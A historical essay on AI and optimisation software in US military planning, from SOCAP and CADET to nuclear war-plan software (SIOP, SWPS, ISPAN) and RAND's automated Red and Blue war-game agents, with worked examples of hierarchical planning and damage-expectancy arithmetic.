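In the 1990s the ARPA-Rome Planning Initiative, the programme that included DART, also funded software to generate courses of action. Its main military example was SOCAP, which the research institute SRI International built around its SIPE-2 planner. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski, 1996) is SRI's final account of SOCAP.

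SIPE-2 used hierarchical planning. It started with a broad goal, replaced it with smaller goals, and went on until every part of the plan was an action that a unit could carry out. For each goal it had a set of operators, which are templates for achieving a goal of that kind. An operator has preconditions and effects, like the actions in any automated planner, and also lists the steps involved. SOCAP worked through five levels:

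1. The user chose a general strategy, such as a show of force or a full defence.
2. The program added the enemy threats as goals to deal with, and the user and program chose the operations, forces and destinations for each.
3. It began to plan how those forces would get there.
4. It added stops on the way where necessary, and calculated how long the movements would take.
5. It filled in the remaining movements.

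Suppose a commander wants an armoured brigade to reach an inland town by day 14, through a port that hostile militia hold. An operator called "move by sea" splits this goal into securing the port, unloading the brigade and driving it to the town. The planner then expands each of these goals separately at the next level. To secure the port, marines might land first and engineers then clear mines from the harbour. Engineers must also repair a bridge to open the road. At first the planner may specify only "an engineer company" and leave the choice of company until more information is available. SIPE-2 also delayed such choices, because early ones often turn out to be wrong.

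Suppose that only one engineer company is available. The first draft in the table below then contains two conflicts.

| Action | Length | First draft | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines sail to the port | 2 days | Day 0–2 | Day 0–2 |
| Marines drive out the militia | 2 days | Day 2–4 | Day 2–4 |
| Engineers clear the mines | 3 days | Day 4–7 | Day 4–7 |
| Engineers repair the bridge | 2 days | Day 4–6 | Day 7–9 |
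| Brigade loads and sails | 6 days | Day 0–6 | Day 0–6 |
| Brigade unloads | 4 days | Day 6–10 | Day 7–11 |
| Brigade drives to the town | 1 day | Day 10–11 | Day 11–12 |

The ships would begin unloading on day 6, while the harbour is still mined. Unloading requires a secure port, so the planner adds a rule that it must come after the mine clearance. The engineers are also assigned two jobs at once. The planner can look for another engineer company or schedule the jobs one after the other. Doing them in sequence would not delay the brigade, because the bridge will be ready on day 9 and the brigade does not need it until day 11.

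The planner next checks the timing. To arrive by day 14, the brigade must start unloading by day 9, so the mine clearance can run two days late without delaying the arrival past the deadline. If the clearance takes six days instead of three, the brigade arrives on day 15 and the plan fails. The planner then has to return to an earlier choice and try another operator, such as flying part of the brigade to an airfield near the town.

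According to Bienkowski, SIPE-2 alone could not reason about time and handled shared resources too rigidly. SRI added Tachyon, a General Electric program that worked out how a limit on one date affected the others. At the end of the project, SOCAP still created a separate goal for each enemy threat and could not group threats that were close together, so it might send two units where a human planner would send one.

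Because SOCAP recorded which actions depended on which, it was useful when circumstances changed. A user could remove a threat, add a goal or take away a unit and see the effect on the rest of the plan. SOCAP could also pass its list of major forces to another program, which added their supporting units and sent the result to DART to test whether transporting them was feasible.

SRI demonstrated the combination in early 1992 at US Central Command in Florida and at the Pentagon. Bienkowski writes that the demonstrations showed "the feasibility (but not the operational effectiveness)" of the approach. SOCAP's military knowledge came from a scenario used to teach officers at a staff college. A program built around one scenario may do much worse on an unfamiliar one. By the end of the project SRI had connected SOCAP to a tool for planning air campaigns, again as a proof of concept.

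O-Plan, from Austin Tate's group at the University of Edinburgh, was another hierarchical planner in the same initiative. It kept an agenda of everything still missing or wrong in a plan, and both people and software could work on the items. That made it easier for an officer to take over part of the job. In later demonstrations, users could build several courses of action and compare them side by side.

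### Reusing old plans and repairing schedules

In the late 1990s, BBN led the development of JADE, a prototype that adapted existing plans, as human planners usually do in a crisis. It searched a library of old deployment plans for one with similar features, reused the useful groups of forces, and helped the human planner replace those that did not fit. A generative planner (one that builds plans from actions, as SIPE-2 did) suggested how to adapt the old material. JADE was meant to let one person assemble a first deployment data file in less than an hour.

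This method needs fewer hand-written operators, because the old plans already contain much of the knowledge. But they also contain mistakes. If the planners of an evacuation five years ago forgot water purification equipment, and the troops managed only because a nearby ally lent them some, the stored plan will look complete, and a program that copies it will leave the equipment out again, perhaps in a country with no ally nearby to lend it.

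Stephen Smith's group at Carnegie Mellon University worked on a narrower problem for the Air Force's Air Mobility Command, which runs US military airlift and aerial refuelling. The command has to assign aircraft and crews to missions every day, and new requests keep arriving after it has told the crews what to do. Smith's scheduler therefore changed the existing schedule as little as it could. If an urgent mission needed an aircraft from a base that had none free, the program took a less urgent mission off the schedule, preferably one with many other possible times or bases, and gave its aircraft to the urgent one. It then tried to place the displaced mission elsewhere, which might mean moving a third. If the program could place every mission, it kept the new schedule. Otherwise, it restored the old one and could show the user which requirements to relax.

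The developers reported in 2004 that the scheduler was entering operational use at the command's control centre, which makes it one of the more successful products of this research. It had advantages that SOCAP lacked. The command already had records of aircraft, crews and flying times, the same kind of decision came up every day, and users could easily see whether a proposed change was an improvement. The scheduler also did not have to determine why a mission should fly.

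### CADET against human staffs

Very few of these projects compared the software's plans with people's plans. The best-known comparison involved CADET, a tool for Army battle planning developed around 2000 by a team under Alexander Kott, who also worked on replanning medical evacuations. CADET took a commander's outline of a battle, which might be a few main tasks, and expanded it into a detailed schedule of who would do what and when. As it built the schedule, it estimated routes, fuel use, losses and the enemy's likely reactions.

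Kott's team took five brigade-level scenarios from past exercises for which the human staffs' schedules still existed. CADET produced its own schedule for each in under two minutes, and a retired officer spent about twenty minutes checking and editing the result, changing no more than two or three percent of the entries. The team put the human and computer schedules into the same format, and nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded them out of ten without being told which were which.

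| | Time for one schedule | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Human staffs | About 16 person-hours | 4.4 |
| CADET with one officer editing | About 20 minutes | 4.2 |

The difference in grades was not statistically significant, and the saving in labour was very large. But the grades show only that the two kinds of schedule were of similar quality, and both averaged less than half marks. The officers' grades varied so much, with a standard deviation of about two points, that a test of this size could have missed a real difference of most of a point, even if all nine officers had graded all five scenarios.

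The comparison also favored CADET in one respect, because a human had already made the main decisions in the outline and the test covered only the detailed work that follows a choice of course of action. No one fought the battles, even in a simulation, to find out which schedules would have worked. Some of the sixteen person-hours were also useful, because officers who argue over a schedule learn why each unit is where it is, which helps when the enemy does something unexpected. CADET went on to other Army experiments but does not seem to have become standard equipment for brigade staffs.

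### Deep Green

In 2008 DARPA went further with Deep Green, a programme named after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A brigade commander would draw a plan on a screen and explain it aloud, and the software would turn the drawing into a detailed course of action. It would then simulate the plan against several possible enemy plans, before and during the battle. As reports arrived, another part of the system would estimate which of the simulated futures the battle was heading towards. If there was no good plan for that future, the software would warn the commander in time to make one.

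John Surdu, the Army officer who ran the programme, wanted commanders to have options ready before they needed them. The difficulty, as in automated planning generally, is that the possibilities multiply at every step. If each side has three options at each of five points in a battle, the battle can unfold in 9^5, or 59,049, ways. Software can discard the unlikely ones, but it needs reliable estimates of what is likely, and an enemy has every reason to do what those estimates rule out. Chess also has many possible futures, but both players can see all the pieces, and the rules fix exactly what each move does. A brigade commander may not know where half the enemy's units are, and any simulation of a firefight is a rough guess.

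DARPA ended the programme in the early 2010s, and the Army never adopted the forecasting system as standard equipment. The drawing and speech interface lasted longer. A version called Sketch-Thru-Plan let officers enter units and tasks by sketching and talking, which saved much of the clicking through menus, and the Army and Marine Corps were trying it out in the years up to 2015. As with DART, the part that was easiest to use in practice helped people record and edit their own plans.

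### Why most prototypes stayed prototypes

Callero and colleagues, who developed TATR, thought that writing down experts' knowledge was slow but worthwhile. Experts find it hard to say what they know, and they often see that their first explanation is wrong once a programmer turns it into an exact rule. The developers saw this as a benefit because each round of correction taught both the experts and the programmers something about targeting. They hoped the Air Force would use TATR to store such knowledge in peacetime.

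A one-year trial of ANALYST, an Army expert system that interpreted the battlefield situation, gave reasons for doubt. Roland and Shiman report that the system received "enthusiastic reviews" from the Army. Marsh's account, which came from the developer, the MITRE Corporation, is less favourable. MITRE had planned to improve the program's knowledge in a garrison, but a change of site meant that it had to try the unfinished system in operational use. Users would not supply knowledge to an empty program, and gave useful answers only when they had something inadequate to criticise. Some junior enlisted soldiers did their jobs better than the officers but couldn't explain how, and MITRE gave up trying to record what they knew. In such a case, the system lacks the most valuable knowledge, and its output will not show that anything is missing.

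Marsh also reports a more basic criticism from Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. McCown thought expert systems needed constant updating because they represented knowledge as separate, exact statements that did not apply to even slightly different situations. If he was right, more interviews and more rules would only have added to the maintenance work.

Linking the software to official data was also difficult, partly because of secrecy. While FRESH was being built for Pearl Harbor, Carnegie Mellon was developing a related system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Many of its researchers had no security clearance and did not want one. According to Roland and Shiman, they had to guess what the Navy's information looked like and build the system with false data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the real knowledge and removed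 it before returning the program. The Navy still found the system useful, but finding errors this way was laborious. FRESH avoided much of this trouble because it was tested on the fleet's own data from the start.

Critics of SOCAP argued that people do not plan by dividing goals into ever smaller ones, and that a program like SIPE-2 could not represent principles such as economy of force, which means committing no more strength than a task needs. Bienkowski replied that this missed what SOCAP was good for, which was preparing complicated input for a feasibility test, exploring what would happen if something changed, and doing tedious detailed work. Her answer is persuasive, but it reduces SOCAP to an assistant to planners, who may reasonably ask whether a fast editor like DART would do most of the same work without a large set of operators to maintain.

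Some people at the time worried more that users would trust the software too much than that they would trust it too little. Robert McArthur of Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that built expert systems, told a seminar that users might expect the programs to think for them and lose their own expertise. Losing that expertise would be a particular problem for software that depends on experts to keep its rules up to date.

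Budget cuts in 1986 reduced the main part of Strategic Computing from $123.5 million to $83.4 million within months, and the battle-management projects did not get the expected parallel computers. Some insiders told Roland and Shiman that the cuts were why the programme did not achieve more. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, instead blamed the methods of artificial intelligence, which he thought would not scale up to larger problems however much DARPA spent. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, and reduced funding for expert systems research from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. Robert Simpson, who managed artificial intelligence projects under him, answered with a list of more than eighty systems that were in use or had reached the prototype stage, and said that the price of one bomber would pay for the field's research for a decade.

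The cuts cannot fully explain the gap between prototypes and systems in use, since FRESH went into routine use the year after the worst cuts. Simpson's list does not settle the matter either, because it counted both together. A prototype has to work for a demonstration, on a scenario its builders know. A system in service also needs people paid every year to keep its rules up to date. DARPA's job was to fund research and pass the results on, so a military service that already had officers who could write plans would have to pay for this upkeep.

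## How is a nuclear war plan made, and which steps did software take over?

Most of the planning prototypes of the 1980s and 1990s had no service willing to maintain them. But the armed forces have paid to maintain the software for the US nuclear war plan since planners began using it in the 1960s.

The US nuclear war plan was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) from 1961 to 2003. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing for President Kennedy, defines it as the plan for "the optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces" in the initial attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Nuclear planners used "optimum" more loosely than Dantzig had, and more than thirty years later their software still had no single quantity to maximise.

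### From the president to Omaha

In the mid-to-late 1950s nuclear weapons became plentiful, and several US commands had their own, which made their plans hard to coordinate. Two commands might send bombers to the same airfield within minutes of each other. According to *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (Jackson, 1982), a RAND study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the creation of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in 1960 solved this problem. The staff worked at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska and wrote a single plan for every command's bombers and missiles.

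Jackson describes a chain of documents that had changed little since the mid-1970s. The president signed a short statement of what nuclear forces were for, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense turned it into an employment policy, known as the NUWEP. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then wrote a capabilities plan for all US forces, with an annex on nuclear weapons. The staff at Omaha used all three documents to assign particular weapons to particular targets.

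Suppose a president wants to be able to attack an enemy's air force while sparing its cities. The employment policy might specify which kinds of airfield to attack and how much damage to inflict on each. The Joint Chiefs' annex might make this a separate option within the SIOP. Planners in Omaha would then have to decide what to do about an airfield three miles from a city centre, and their decision could affect the people living there more than anything the president had signed.

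Presidents tried to influence these choices. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), a collection of declassified documents, includes the employment policy of 1974, in which civilian officials told commanders to prepare options ranging from limited to major strikes. The Archive adds that the officers at Omaha worked without civilian scrutiny. Jackson notes that the staff followed each document as it was drafted and could comment on it, so they also had some influence over their own instructions.

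### What the planning staff did

The staff worked from the guidance, the forces each commander had committed, intelligence about targets, and data on how well the weapons performed. By 1974 the list of possible targets had more than 25,000 entries, and at the end of the decade it was growing by about ten percent a year. The planners selected installations from this list, chose aim points, assigned weapons, and estimated how many bombers the defences would shoot down. They also set arrival times, because one explosion can destroy a second weapon that arrives too soon after it.

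These choices depend on each other, like the entries in a deployment data file. A missile that carries three warheads can deliver them only within a limited area, which planners call its footprint. If targets A and B fit within one footprint but C lies outside it, planners have to assign C to a different missile. They may then have to move one of that missile's targets to another missile, and so on through the plan.

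The staff then produced the material each crew would need. Bomber crews received flight plans, radar pictures and instructions for jamming enemy radar. According to Jackson, this material filled a couple of filing cabinets for a wing of B-52s. Data for the three generations of submarine missiles then in service went out as computer printouts, disk packs and cassettes.

In *Strategic Target Planning*, Walker (1983) writes that analysts preparing the war plan at Omaha decided which weapon to use on which target in a "manual, computer-assisted mode", and that the computers served mainly to manage information. Walker was an Air Force colonel and physicist who had been a staff scientist there.

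Walker argued against replacing the analysts with what he called a decision-making "black box". One of his two reasons was quality control. The plan involved many separate decisions that relied on military judgement, and an error in the target list would affect everything that came after it, so he wanted people to inspect the plan at several points as it was being made.

His other reason was stability. New intelligence arrived constantly, but crews could not have used a plan that changed with every report, and changing one weapon's target could affect other weapons that took much longer to retarget. Analysts therefore allowed few changes to the plan in force, more to the next revision, and any to the one after that. The people who later replanned medical evacuations also had to decide how much of an existing plan to change. Walker did not consider whether software could have learned or followed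 the analysts' rules for allowing changes, which seems possible for routine cases.

### Damage expectancy

To compare assignments, planners need a number for how likely each one is to succeed. The usual measure is damage expectancy, the probability that an attack does the required damage to its target. For one weapon it is the product of four probabilities: that the weapon survives until launch, that it works, that it gets through the defences, and that it then destroys the target. With invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the result is

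0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.62.

All four values look high, but the weapon fails more than a third of the time. A planner can improve the odds by assigning a second weapon. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.14, so the damage expectancy rises to about 0.86.

But suppose both weapons are at the same base, and a single enemy strike would destroy them together. There is then a 0.1 chance that neither is launched. If they survive, each has a 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684 chance of destroying the target, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.90. Multiplying this by the 0.9 chance of survival gives a 0.81 chance that the target is destroyed.

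| Weapons assigned | All failures independent | One event would destroy all of them before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 can add 1,000 weapons to a plan. If the guidance requires at least 0.85 against each of 1,000 targets, a program that treats the weapons as independent will calculate that 2,000 are enough, while one that allows for the shared base will calculate 3,000. If the guidance requires 0.92, the first program will calculate 3,000, but the second will find no number that is enough, because weapons from one base can't raise the probability above the 0.9 chance that the base survives. The sensible solution is to take the second weapon from somewhere else, but a planner will see this only if the software represents where the weapons are.

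Small changes to the inputs can have equally large effects. If the chance that a weapon works is 0.85 instead of 0.9, two independent weapons give 0.82, and the same 1,000 targets again need a third weapon each. If a planner assumes that the United States would launch before the enemy's missiles arrived, the first probability becomes 1, and two weapons reach 0.90. The number of weapons the plan seems to need then depends on a guess about what a president would do in the first half-hour of a war.

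Walker explains that some of these probabilities were averages from tests of real weapons, while others were best estimates from theory or models. Even the test results might not reflect wartime conditions. The chance of surviving until launch depended on what the enemy attacked first, so American planners also had to imagine a Soviet war plan. A change of 0.05 could affect many weapons, so it is unsurprising that members of the Omaha staff formally disagreed over some of the planning factors in the early 1960s.

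The calculations also assumed a definition of damage. In Walker's time, they considered only a target's vulnerability to blast, so a factory that survived the blast but burned down an hour later would count as undamaged, and the software might recommend another weapon for it.

### Averages and small attacks

Walker's main concern was that planning with averages suits large attacks much better than small ones. An attack on 1,000 independent targets with a damage expectancy of 0.85 would destroy about 850 of them, give or take 25 in most cases. With four targets, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.85 to the fourth power, or 0.52. An option designed to destroy four particular installations would therefore fail to destroy all four almost half the time, even though its damage expectancy is the same as the larger attack's.

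He illustrated this with the only two nuclear attacks in history. The flight to Hiroshima was uneventful, and the bomb exploded within a few hundred feet of its aiming point. Three days later, the second crew made three runs over Kokura, its primary target, but could not see it and flew on to Nagasaki with little fuel left. The bomb missed its aiming point there by at least several thousand feet. The missions had similar plans but such different results that the average describes neither of them.

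This mattered in 1983 because policy was moving towards smaller attacks. James Schlesinger, as Secretary of Defense, had added more limited options in 1974, and President Carter's directive PD-59 carried the change further in 1980. The idea was that a limited attack might persuade an enemy to stop. If the attack missed half its targets or hit a town by mistake, it could have a very different effect, and planners could not have seen that risk from a single figure for damage expectancy. Walker wanted them to calculate the range of possible results for small options, which was practical because fewer weapons were involved. The standard methods for this assumed that errors were unrelated, and he warned that this could be wrong for weapons on the same carrier, such as missiles aboard one submarine.

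### Could a program have chosen the best plan?

Assigning weapons to targets is a classic optimisation problem. In a simple version there are w identical weapons, each with a probability p of destroying whatever it attacks. Target j has a value V_j, and the planner chooses how many weapons, n_j, to send against it. The aim is to maximise

the sum over all targets of V_j × [1 − (1 − p)^n_j],

subject to the n_j being whole numbers that add up to no more than w. Unlike Dantzig's linear programs, this one has diminishing returns. If p is 0.62, the first weapon on a target adds 0.62 to the chance of destroying it, the second adds 0.24 and the third only 0.09.

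The optimum may not be the plan that best meets the guidance. Suppose there are ten weapons and six targets of equal value. The formula puts one weapon on every target and a second on four of them, which destroys 4.6 targets on average. If the guidance requires a damage expectancy of 0.85 wherever possible, putting two weapons on each of five targets and none on the sixth meets that standard for five targets instead of four, but destroys only 4.3 targets on average. Someone has to decide which result is better and whether the sixth target can safely be left alone.

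The real plan had many more such conflicts. U.S. Strategic Command (1994), which had taken over nuclear planning two years earlier, set out its requirements for new software in a document that is now partly declassified. The document lists many measures of a plan's quality, with their importance depending on the situation. It does not combine them into one objective function that a computer could maximise for the whole plan, and leaves the trade-offs to the planners' judgement. Individual tools may well have used optimisation for parts of the job, such as choosing bomber routes.

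### Changing targets during a war

More options also created a practical problem for the weapons. Land-based missiles stored data for a few targets in their guidance computers. If a president chose an option whose data were already stored, the crew only had to select it. If the targets were new, somebody had to calculate the data and load them into the missile. Jackson studied what he called dynamic retargeting, which means assigning new targets when the need is too urgent to wait for the next scheduled revision of the plan.

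Some new options needed no retargeting. If the SIOP already contained an attack on twenty airfields and a president wanted to strike only five of them, the crews could carry out only that part of the plan. But a president might want two airfields from one option, a command post from another, and a supply depot that was not in the SIOP at all. The more such combinations the government wanted available, the more likely the missiles would lack the right targeting data when the order came.

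The difficulty of changing targets varied with the weapon. Crews could change the targets of a Minuteman III missile from their launch control centre. For the older Minuteman II, which could store eight targets, someone had to enter the silo with special tapes. A submarine's missiles received their targets just before launch, because nobody could know beforehand where the submarine would be. Its crew could therefore switch quickly to any target within range for which it had the data on board. Bomber crews needed maps at three scales, and most units had detailed target maps only for their assigned areas.

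Jackson examined six situations in which forces might need new targets.

| Situation | Why targets might change | How serious the problem was |
|---|---|---|
| Normal peacetime | Stronger Soviet air defences block a bomber's route | Minor: there is time, and every organisation is working normally |
| Crisis | Intelligence finds new targets, or the president asks for new options | Moderate: more urgent, but nothing is damaged |
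| War in one region | Long-range bombers or missiles support the forces there | Moderate: headquarters in the United States are still intact |
| Limited Soviet nuclear attack | The president wants a small reply that is not in the plan | Moderate: few weapons are involved, and most of the planning system survives |
| Carrying out the SIOP | Some weapons fail or are destroyed, leaving their targets uncovered | Serious: urgent, with planning organisations damaged or destroyed |
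| Operations after the first exchange | Surviving forces need new orders | Serious: the same damage, and some targets may be unknown to the crews |

Jackson considered only the last two situations serious, because in both the staff at Omaha might no longer exist. That staff selected the targets, sorted them by the type of weapon to use, and grouped them into bomber flights and missile footprints. A president could survive with a working radio link to a submarine but have nobody to turn a decision into instructions its crew could use. Jackson also doubted that reconnaissance satellites and the centres that processed their data would last long, so information would be poor. He added that the United States had given "an infinitesimal fraction" of its planning effort to what would happen after the first exchange.

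A second planning centre was one solution, but an enemy would probably attack both at once. Airborne command posts might survive longer, but they had little room for computers and data. Jackson preferred to ensure the work could be divided if necessary. The Joint Chiefs' surviving staff would select the targets and sort them by weapon, and the crews would do the grouping. Submarine crews already had the equipment for this, while Minuteman crews could do it only by trial and error. A plan made this way would be less efficient than one from Omaha, and its weapons would be more likely to interfere with one another.

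His solutions required very little automated reasoning. He suggested sorting targets by weapon with nomographs, printed charts that a person reads with a ruler. He also suggested sending every bomber unit a full set of maps. He assumed that a president or a lawful successor would be alive to give the orders, and he did not consider letting software or crews choose targets on their own.

DARPA also funded the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment in the same decade that it was paying for expert systems for the Pacific Fleet and the Army. The name combines two things that Jackson found lacking, a planning system that could survive an attack and one that could produce new plans afterwards. In this field, adaptive planning means making or changing a nuclear strike plan during a crisis or war. The experiment is much harder to trace than DART or FRESH, and it remains unclear which methods it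 used, how its developers tested it, and whether any of its software reached the planners at Omaha. It does not appear in Strategic Command's own summary of how its planning system developed.

### Modernising the Strategic War Planning System

By the early 1990s the software at Omaha had become a collection of programs called the Strategic War Planning System (SWPS). It ran mainly on an IBM mainframe and contained about 20 million lines of code. Its designers built it to plan one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, which had since dissolved. Strategic Command now wanted to be able to plan smaller attacks anywhere in the world, sometimes at short notice, but it had less money. In autumn 1992 its commander ordered a review of the whole system.

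The review concluded that the main planning tools were adequate if the programmers improved them, and that much of the delay came from how the staff worked. Under the old process, the staff largely rebuilt the plan for each revision. The review proposed a "Living SIOP", in which most weapons would keep their targets from one version to the next. If the enemy closed one airfield and opened another, planners would change only the affected assignments. They would revise more of the plan when the forces changed substantially, and repeat the full process only when the president or the Pentagon issued major new guidance.

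This saves time, just as adapting an old deployment plan does, but it has a similar weakness. An assignment that made sense five years ago can survive many small changes without anyone asking whether the target still matters. Strategic Command asked for software to measure how much each change reduced the quality of the plan. That would help with gradual decline, but it would be less useful against an assumption that was wrong from the start.

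The process still needed many people. The requirements allow for about 30 planners working on targets, 50 assigning weapons, 50 on analysis and 9 checking quality. The new system would move them from the mainframe to workstations and give them shared data and tools that looked alike. It would test plans against each weapon's physical limits, such as a bomber's range or the angle at which a warhead can re-enter the atmosphere. It would also exchange data with other military systems, including JOPES, the deployment database.

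According to the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes information on nuclear weapons, the time needed to develop and maintain the SIOP fell from 18 months to 15, with a goal of 6 once the new system was complete. The programmers merged 24 databases into one and cut the number of types of data tenfold. Strategic Command expected to need 26 percent fewer people, which would save more than $13 million a year. The Federation does not give a source for these figures or say whether the staff ever reached the six-month goal, and its account reads as though much of it came from the programme office.

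Merging the databases was probably as important as any new algorithm. If the people choosing targets and the people planning flights keep separate lists, a correction to an airfield's position in one list must be copied to the other, or the bomber's route may be wrong. With 24 databases, there are many chances to miss an update. A single database removes that problem, although a wrong position entered there reaches everyone.

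In July 1997 Air Force testers tried the new missile-planning software while the staff was using it to prepare a real SIOP. They judged it mainly on how long planning took and on the percentage of "field aborts", or missions that turned out to be unworkable when the data reached the weapons. The software performed as required, and its users thought it much better than the old system. The testers found shortcomings in its document production, error handling and complexity. Neither main criterion directly measured whether the software matched weapons to targets better than before. Strategic Command had set no numerical standard for that, and had asked its planners to judge from past experience whether the new plans were at least as good as the old ones.

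Adaptive planning had its own time limits, which remain classified. They covered the time from when national guidance arrived until the staff finished a plan, but not the time needed to approve the plan, send it to the forces, or complete the detailed work at each base. A president who asked for a new option would therefore wait longer than the official limit suggests.

### ISPAN, and learning from data

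In the 2000s the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN) replaced SWPS. It covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons, so that staffs can compare the two kinds of attack on the same target. A series of numbered operation plans replaced the SIOP in 2003.

By the end of the twentieth century, software had taken over most of the storage and arithmetic in nuclear planning, and many of the checks that a plan was physically possible. It calculated missile data, aircraft routes, arrival times and damage expectancy, mostly by ordinary calculation or by applying fixed rules. People still wrote the guidance, chose among conflicting aims and decided which changes to the plan to accept.

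SWPS used data from weapon tests only as an engineer would, to estimate quantities such as reliability. If 90 of 100 test missiles worked, a planner could enter 0.9 as the missile's reliability in the next plan. Unlike Callero's missile-defence program, the tools that Strategic Command described in 1994 did not adjust how they made choices. It is unclear whether any part of ISPAN does so now. A learned model for nuclear planning would, like Callero's, have only simulated wars to learn from.

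## What happens when software plays a government in a nuclear crisis?

Planners can't rehearse a nuclear war, so to see how a plan might unfold they have to play it against an imagined opponent. The damage calculations behind the SIOP treated the enemy only as a set of targets and defences. A war game adds a government that can retaliate, negotiate or panic. Someone has to decide how that government behaves, and that choice can determine which plan looks best.

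Suppose a staff is considering a small nuclear strike to frighten an enemy into stopping a conventional war. The staff scores an end to the war as a gain of 10, a full-scale nuclear war as a loss of 100, and holding back as 0. If p is the chance that the enemy stops, the strike is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above about 0.91. The strike scores 4.5 and looks worthwhile against a simulated enemy that backs down 95 percent of the time, but it scores −6.5 against one that backs down 85 percent of the time. Nobody has data that could show which rate is closer to a real enemy's, so a planner who trusts the result is relying on the judgment of whoever built the simulated one.

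Since 1980, researchers and intelligence services have modelled such opponents with if-then rules, with weighted indicators and, most recently, with language models.

### RAND replaces the players

In 1979 the US Department of Defense asked for new methods of analysing nuclear strategy, largely because of Andrew Marshall, its director of net assessment. In response, RAND began work on the Rand Strategy Assessment Center in April 1980. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), who worked on the project, explain in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* that American analysts had too often reduced nuclear war to a duel between missile forces. Davis and Winnefeld believed that Soviet planners expected a longer war in which nuclear and conventional forces worked together. American analysts needed an opponent who did not think like an American, because a threat's power to deter Soviet leaders would depend on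 how those leaders saw it.

Before software played governments, people did so in war games. A Red team played the Soviet Union, a Blue team played the United States, and a control team played everyone else and announced the results of battles. These games trained officers well but made poor experiments. They took so long that organisers could rarely replay one with a single decision changed, and players seldom recorded their reasons. If Blue lost, the cause might have been Blue's plan, the temperament of the officer playing Red, or a ruling by the control team.

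RAND replaced the teams with programs called agents. The Red Agent made Soviet decisions and the Blue Agent made American ones. The Scenario Agent decided for other countries whether to grant bases, ask a superpower for help or join the fighting. The Force Agent kept track of military forces around the world and calculated the results of combat. People could still take over any of these roles. An analyst could also change one assumption, such as whether France joined the war, and run the war again.

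The version in use by 1983 needed four or five operators and a supervising analyst, and took up to twenty minutes for each superpower's move. A game might last 10 to 30 moves, so even a long game could finish in about ten hours if nobody had to stop to write new rules.

### How the Red Agent chose its next move

RAND demonstrated the first Red Agent in January 1981. *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984), written by the centre's director, describes how the program chose its actions. It represented the state of the world as a point in fifteen dimensions, including the location and level of the conflict. The developers had prescribed actions for a fairly small number of points. In a new situation, Red found the nearest of these points and carried out the action prescribed for it.

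Which stored situation was "nearest" depended on how the developers scaled each dimension, which meant judging how to compare unlike quantities. In an invented case with only two dimensions, the new situation scores 6 for the level of fighting and 3 for enemy mobilisation. One stored situation, at 4 and 3, has the action "wait", and another, at 6 and 6, has the action "attack the enemy's airfields". The first is 2 units away and the second is 3, so Red waits. If the developers count the level of fighting double, the first is 4 units away and the second is still 3, so Red attacks.

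By 1984 the method was more elaborate, and each superpower followed a war plan that included conditions for abandoning it. At Red's turn, the program first checked whether any of those conditions had been met. If none had, Red continued with its plan without making a new decision, much as large organisations do. Otherwise, the program used a set of rules representing the national leadership to look for a replacement. These rules eliminated plans that did not suit the situation, the leadership's aims or its limits on escalation.

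Red then tested the remaining plan in a game within the game, using its own model of Blue, assumptions about other countries and estimates of combat. If the plan succeeded, rules for the lower levels of command filled in the details, and the Force Agent carried out the orders. If it failed, Red tried changing its operational strategy first, then its objectives, and finally its limits on escalation.

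The developers deliberately allowed Red's model of Blue to be wrong, because real governments misjudge each other. Suppose Red assumes that Blue will give way if Soviet troops move into Iran quickly, but the real Blue Agent has a rule to send forces as soon as an invasion begins. Red's test will show an easy success, and Red will invade. The two superpowers will then be fighting a war that Red would not have started if it had a better model of Blue.

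Since RAND could not know how Soviet leaders would behave, it wrote several versions of them, called Ivans, and several American leaderships, called Sams. Nine qualities defined each Ivan, including its willingness to take risks, its view of American resolve and its readiness to accept heavy losses. Davis and Winnefeld give the example of a worldwide alert of US forces. Ivan 1, an adventurous leadership with contempt for the United States, might see the alert as the least a timid country would do and go ahead with its plans. Ivan 2 might be alarmed and change its plans, so a planner who tested the alert only against Ivan 2 would conclude that alerts work.

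In 1982 RAND tried the system on a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia. Over five runs, RAND varied the American forces, the American leadership or the behaviour of other countries, and the endings ranged from a partition of Iran to nuclear war between the superpowers. The developers called their assumptions crude, so the runs are weak evidence of which ending was likely, but they show how much changing one assumption could alter the outcome.

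### What the builders warned about

TATR's developers could interview officers whose job was choosing targets, but RAND had no equivalent experts because, as Davis pointed out, no one had fought a nuclear war. This also made the program's performance hard to measure. In 1984 the game ran from beginning to end, but Davis said it had far too few war plans and rules for national leaders. The game's developers laid out the rules to make gaps easy to see, and the agents alerted the user when they had only very general guidance for a decision.

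Davis and Winnefeld also cautioned that the system could not predict the course of a war or prove that one strategy was better than another, though it could bring out hidden assumptions and check whether an argument was complete and consistent. They worried that some users would treat it as omniscient, and that advocates would show officials only the few runs that matched their existing views. Speed makes this second danger worse, because a hundred quick runs can look like a hundred pieces of evidence even when they all rely on the same mistaken rule about Soviet leaders.

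RAND's colleagues sometimes called the system an "assumptions trap". Planners ordinarily write a scenario before the analysis begins, but this system produced the scenario as a result. An analyst who wanted a particular war to occur therefore had to state what each government would have to believe to bring it about. This requirement was probably the most useful part of the project, and it did not depend on the agents being accurate.

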